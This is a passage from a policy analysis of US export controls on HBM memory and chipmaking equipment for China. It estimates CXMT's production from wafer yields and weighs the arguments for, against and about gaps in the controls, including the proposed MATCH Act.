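| 5,000 | 40% | 1.05 million | 131,000 |
| 5,000 | 70% | 1.84 million | 230,000 |
| 30,000 | 25% | 3.9 million | 490,000 |
| 30,000 | 40% | 6.3 million | 790,000 |
| 30,000 | 70% | 11.0 million | 1.38 million |

Raising the stack yield from 25% to 70% gives CXMT enough memory for 2.8 times as many processors from the same wafers. A few engineers who know how to fix a stacking process could therefore add as much to China's supply as a very large order of machines. This is the best argument for guarding stacking know-how at least as carefully as equipment.

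The estimate is rough. If the reported yield of 20% to 30% already includes dies that failed before stacking, the calculation counts those failures twice, and the figure of 82,000 should be 117,000. If each processor used four stacks instead of eight, every result would double. The memory also seems to be slower than other firms' HBM3E, so a processor that uses it may do less work.

The largest uncertainty is how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. It could easily spare more than 5,000 a month, but high prices for ordinary DRAM discourage it from doing so, regardless of the export rules.

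Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C processors, according to The Decoder. With the inputs used here, that would take about 5,400 wafers a month at a 70% yield and about 15,000 at 25%. The forecast therefore fits CXMT's estimated wafers only if its yield was already as good as SK hynix's. CXMT was still making HBM3E in small quantities late in the year, so the forecast was almost certainly too high for 2026, though it could turn out about right for 2027.

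### The case that the controls are working

People who think the controls work point to how few AI processors China can make. The research institute Epoch AI calls HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's production in the near term. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

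China's negotiating position supports this view. SemiAnalysis observed in 2025 that Beijing was using trade talks to seek looser restrictions on HBM, but not lithography tools or access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Beijing would be unlikely to use its bargaining power on a product that Chinese firms did not badly need, though it may have chosen HBM partly because it thought it could get it. Chinese AI chipmakers have also struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise their output, according to unnamed people cited in The Standard.

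Opponents of further controls answer that Huawei is growing quickly anyway. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

If each of those processors used eight stacks, Huawei needed about 4.6 million stacks in six months. At 5,000 wafers a month and a 25% yield, CXMT could have made only about 330,000 in that time, and it had not yet begun its HBM3E run. Nearly all the memory must have come from somewhere else, unless many of the processors used fewer stacks or ordinary memory. Tiahrt's figure is good evidence that Huawei still had a large supply despite the ban on HBM, but it gives little reason to think that Chinese HBM has replaced foreign HBM.

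Some of the shortage would exist even without the controls. SK hynix has said that demand for HBM exceeds supply, so Chinese firms would have to compete for it even if they could buy it legally, though they would probably pay less than smugglers charge. Epoch AI expects the gap in memory supply to narrow as Chinese production grows through 2030. In its view, the controls give the United States and its allies an advantage for several years, after which memory will matter less.

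### The case that they have gaps

Others want stricter controls because Chinese factories have kept buying foreign machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* states that CXMT and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, have each received tens of billions of dollars' worth of tools. They still get large amounts of chemicals and materials that only foreign firms make. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, calls the existing rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies".

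Chinese buyers' share of equipment sales at ASML, the Dutch firm that makes most lithography machines, rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The estimate covers factories making all kinds of chips, so it does not show how many machines the memory maker CXMT has.

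Servicing is another gap in the controls. Toolmakers keep engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may, even machines they could no longer sell there. These engineers also bring know-how, so the gap affects two of the three routes.

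Much of this trade was legal, and the US rule changes of January 2025 closed part of the gap. Supporters of tighter controls fairly point out that the changes did not stop allied firms from servicing the equipment CXMT already had. But they sometimes overstate their case. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), although China already has hundreds of the tools and makes chips with them.

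### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced a bill in April 2026 to close these gaps. The House text as introduced, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), names CXMT among the firms that warrant comprehensive controls. The bill would ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip firms by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

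Under the House text, US agencies would have 60 days to list the machines and factories the law covers. They would also ask allied governments to adopt matching controls within 150 days. If the allies did not, the agencies would have to impose the controls on those countries' exports. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The law would expire after five years.

If the bill becomes law in late December 2026, the first deadline would fall in late May 2027 and the extended one in late August. CXMT could spend those months buying machines for its new factories, much as Chinese firms bought HBM in December 2024. The drafters foresaw this, so to extend the deadline, the agencies would have to explain what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

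Lawmakers have already weakened the bill in two places. An amendment removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures. The original text also required the agencies to refuse permission for servicing machines in the listed factories, but a later change would let foreign toolmakers service them with US permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The clause's effect will depend on how many licences the administration grants.

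Even a strict ban on servicing might have done less than its supporters hoped. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think China's advanced tools would stop working within a year without foreign support. But ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their service engineers in China, and Chinese firms could hire them instead. Spare parts would be harder to replace. Lithography machines periodically need new lasers, and according to ChinaTalk, the bill doesn't make clear whether the laser's maker could still supply them.

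The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require a way of tracking exported chips. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that in early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

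Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Idaho Business Review's *Micron urges Congress to tighten chip tool export rules targeting China* (2026). Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held round-table meetings with members of Congress. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026) reports that Micron told lawmakers Washington must do more to curb China's progress in memory.

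Micron competes with CXMT and would profit if CXMT grew more slowly, particularly while memory is scarce and expensive. It also has less to lose from Chinese retaliation than most firms, because China has barred its chips from critical infrastructure since 2023. Its argument may still be right, but lawmakers should not rely on Micron alone for information about CXMT.

Samsung and SK hynix have mixed interests, because they compete with CXMT and also run large factories in China. 고 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, on the South Korean site Newsway, that the bill could make it harder for them to expand those factories or move them to newer processes, depending on the exemptions they get. They might benefit in the longer run, since the bill would slow CXMT and YMTC.

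### The case that they speed up Chinese self-reliance

The third position is that controls push China to build its own industry and reduce sales for the firms best placed to stay ahead of China. In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an interest, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Hindustan Times notes that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more, and that these sales help pay for their research.

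The best evidence for this view is the broker Bernstein's figure that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Tiahrt draws a parallel with his 1998 vote in Congress to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign firms responded by building satellites without American parts.

The Dutch government opposes the bill on similar grounds, and also disputes Washington's authority over exports from other countries. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The Dutch say they share the security concern but would rather judge each export licence separately. The European Commission has also called on Congress to drop the bill.

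China's government objects more strongly. In July it denounced the plan to add the measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its commerce ministry had said in April that it would take whatever countermeasures it thought necessary. Under regulations issued that month, Chinese authorities can fine foreign companies or freeze their assets for carrying out foreign laws that Beijing considers improper. A toolmaker that complied with the US measures could therefore be penalised in China. The Chinese industry prefers to answer that it can manage without foreign help. CXMT, for example, says it developed its G5 process with Chinese equipment makers.

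Supporters of controls can reply that China was subsidising its own toolmakers long before 2021, so the controls cannot explain the whole rise in those toolmakers' share. They can also point out that Chinese firms bought so many ASML machines because no Chinese machine was good enough. The House text also addresses the objection with a provision that toolmakers such as Naura should not benefit from American or allied components, but this provision only expresses the view of Congress and would not be binding.

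China can replace some foreign machines much faster than others. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, but Chinese lithography tools are not. Controls on tools for making vias will therefore probably delay China less than controls on lithography for the dies, and the argument about self-reliance is stronger for the part of HBM that CXMT has only just begun to learn.

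A ban on servicing could also move know-how to China. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein says that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese firm that hopes to make its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. The weaker licensing clause makes this less likely as long as Washington grants some licences.

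The HBM ban itself probably does most to encourage self-reliance. If Huawei and Cambricon could buy SK hynix's memory freely, they would have little reason to test CXMT's slower, more expensive product. Because of the ban, CXMT has customers who will pay for its early failures. But lifting the ban would give those customers millions of good stacks at once. One million stacks from SK hynix would equip more processors than CXMT could in a year and a half at its present scale and yield.
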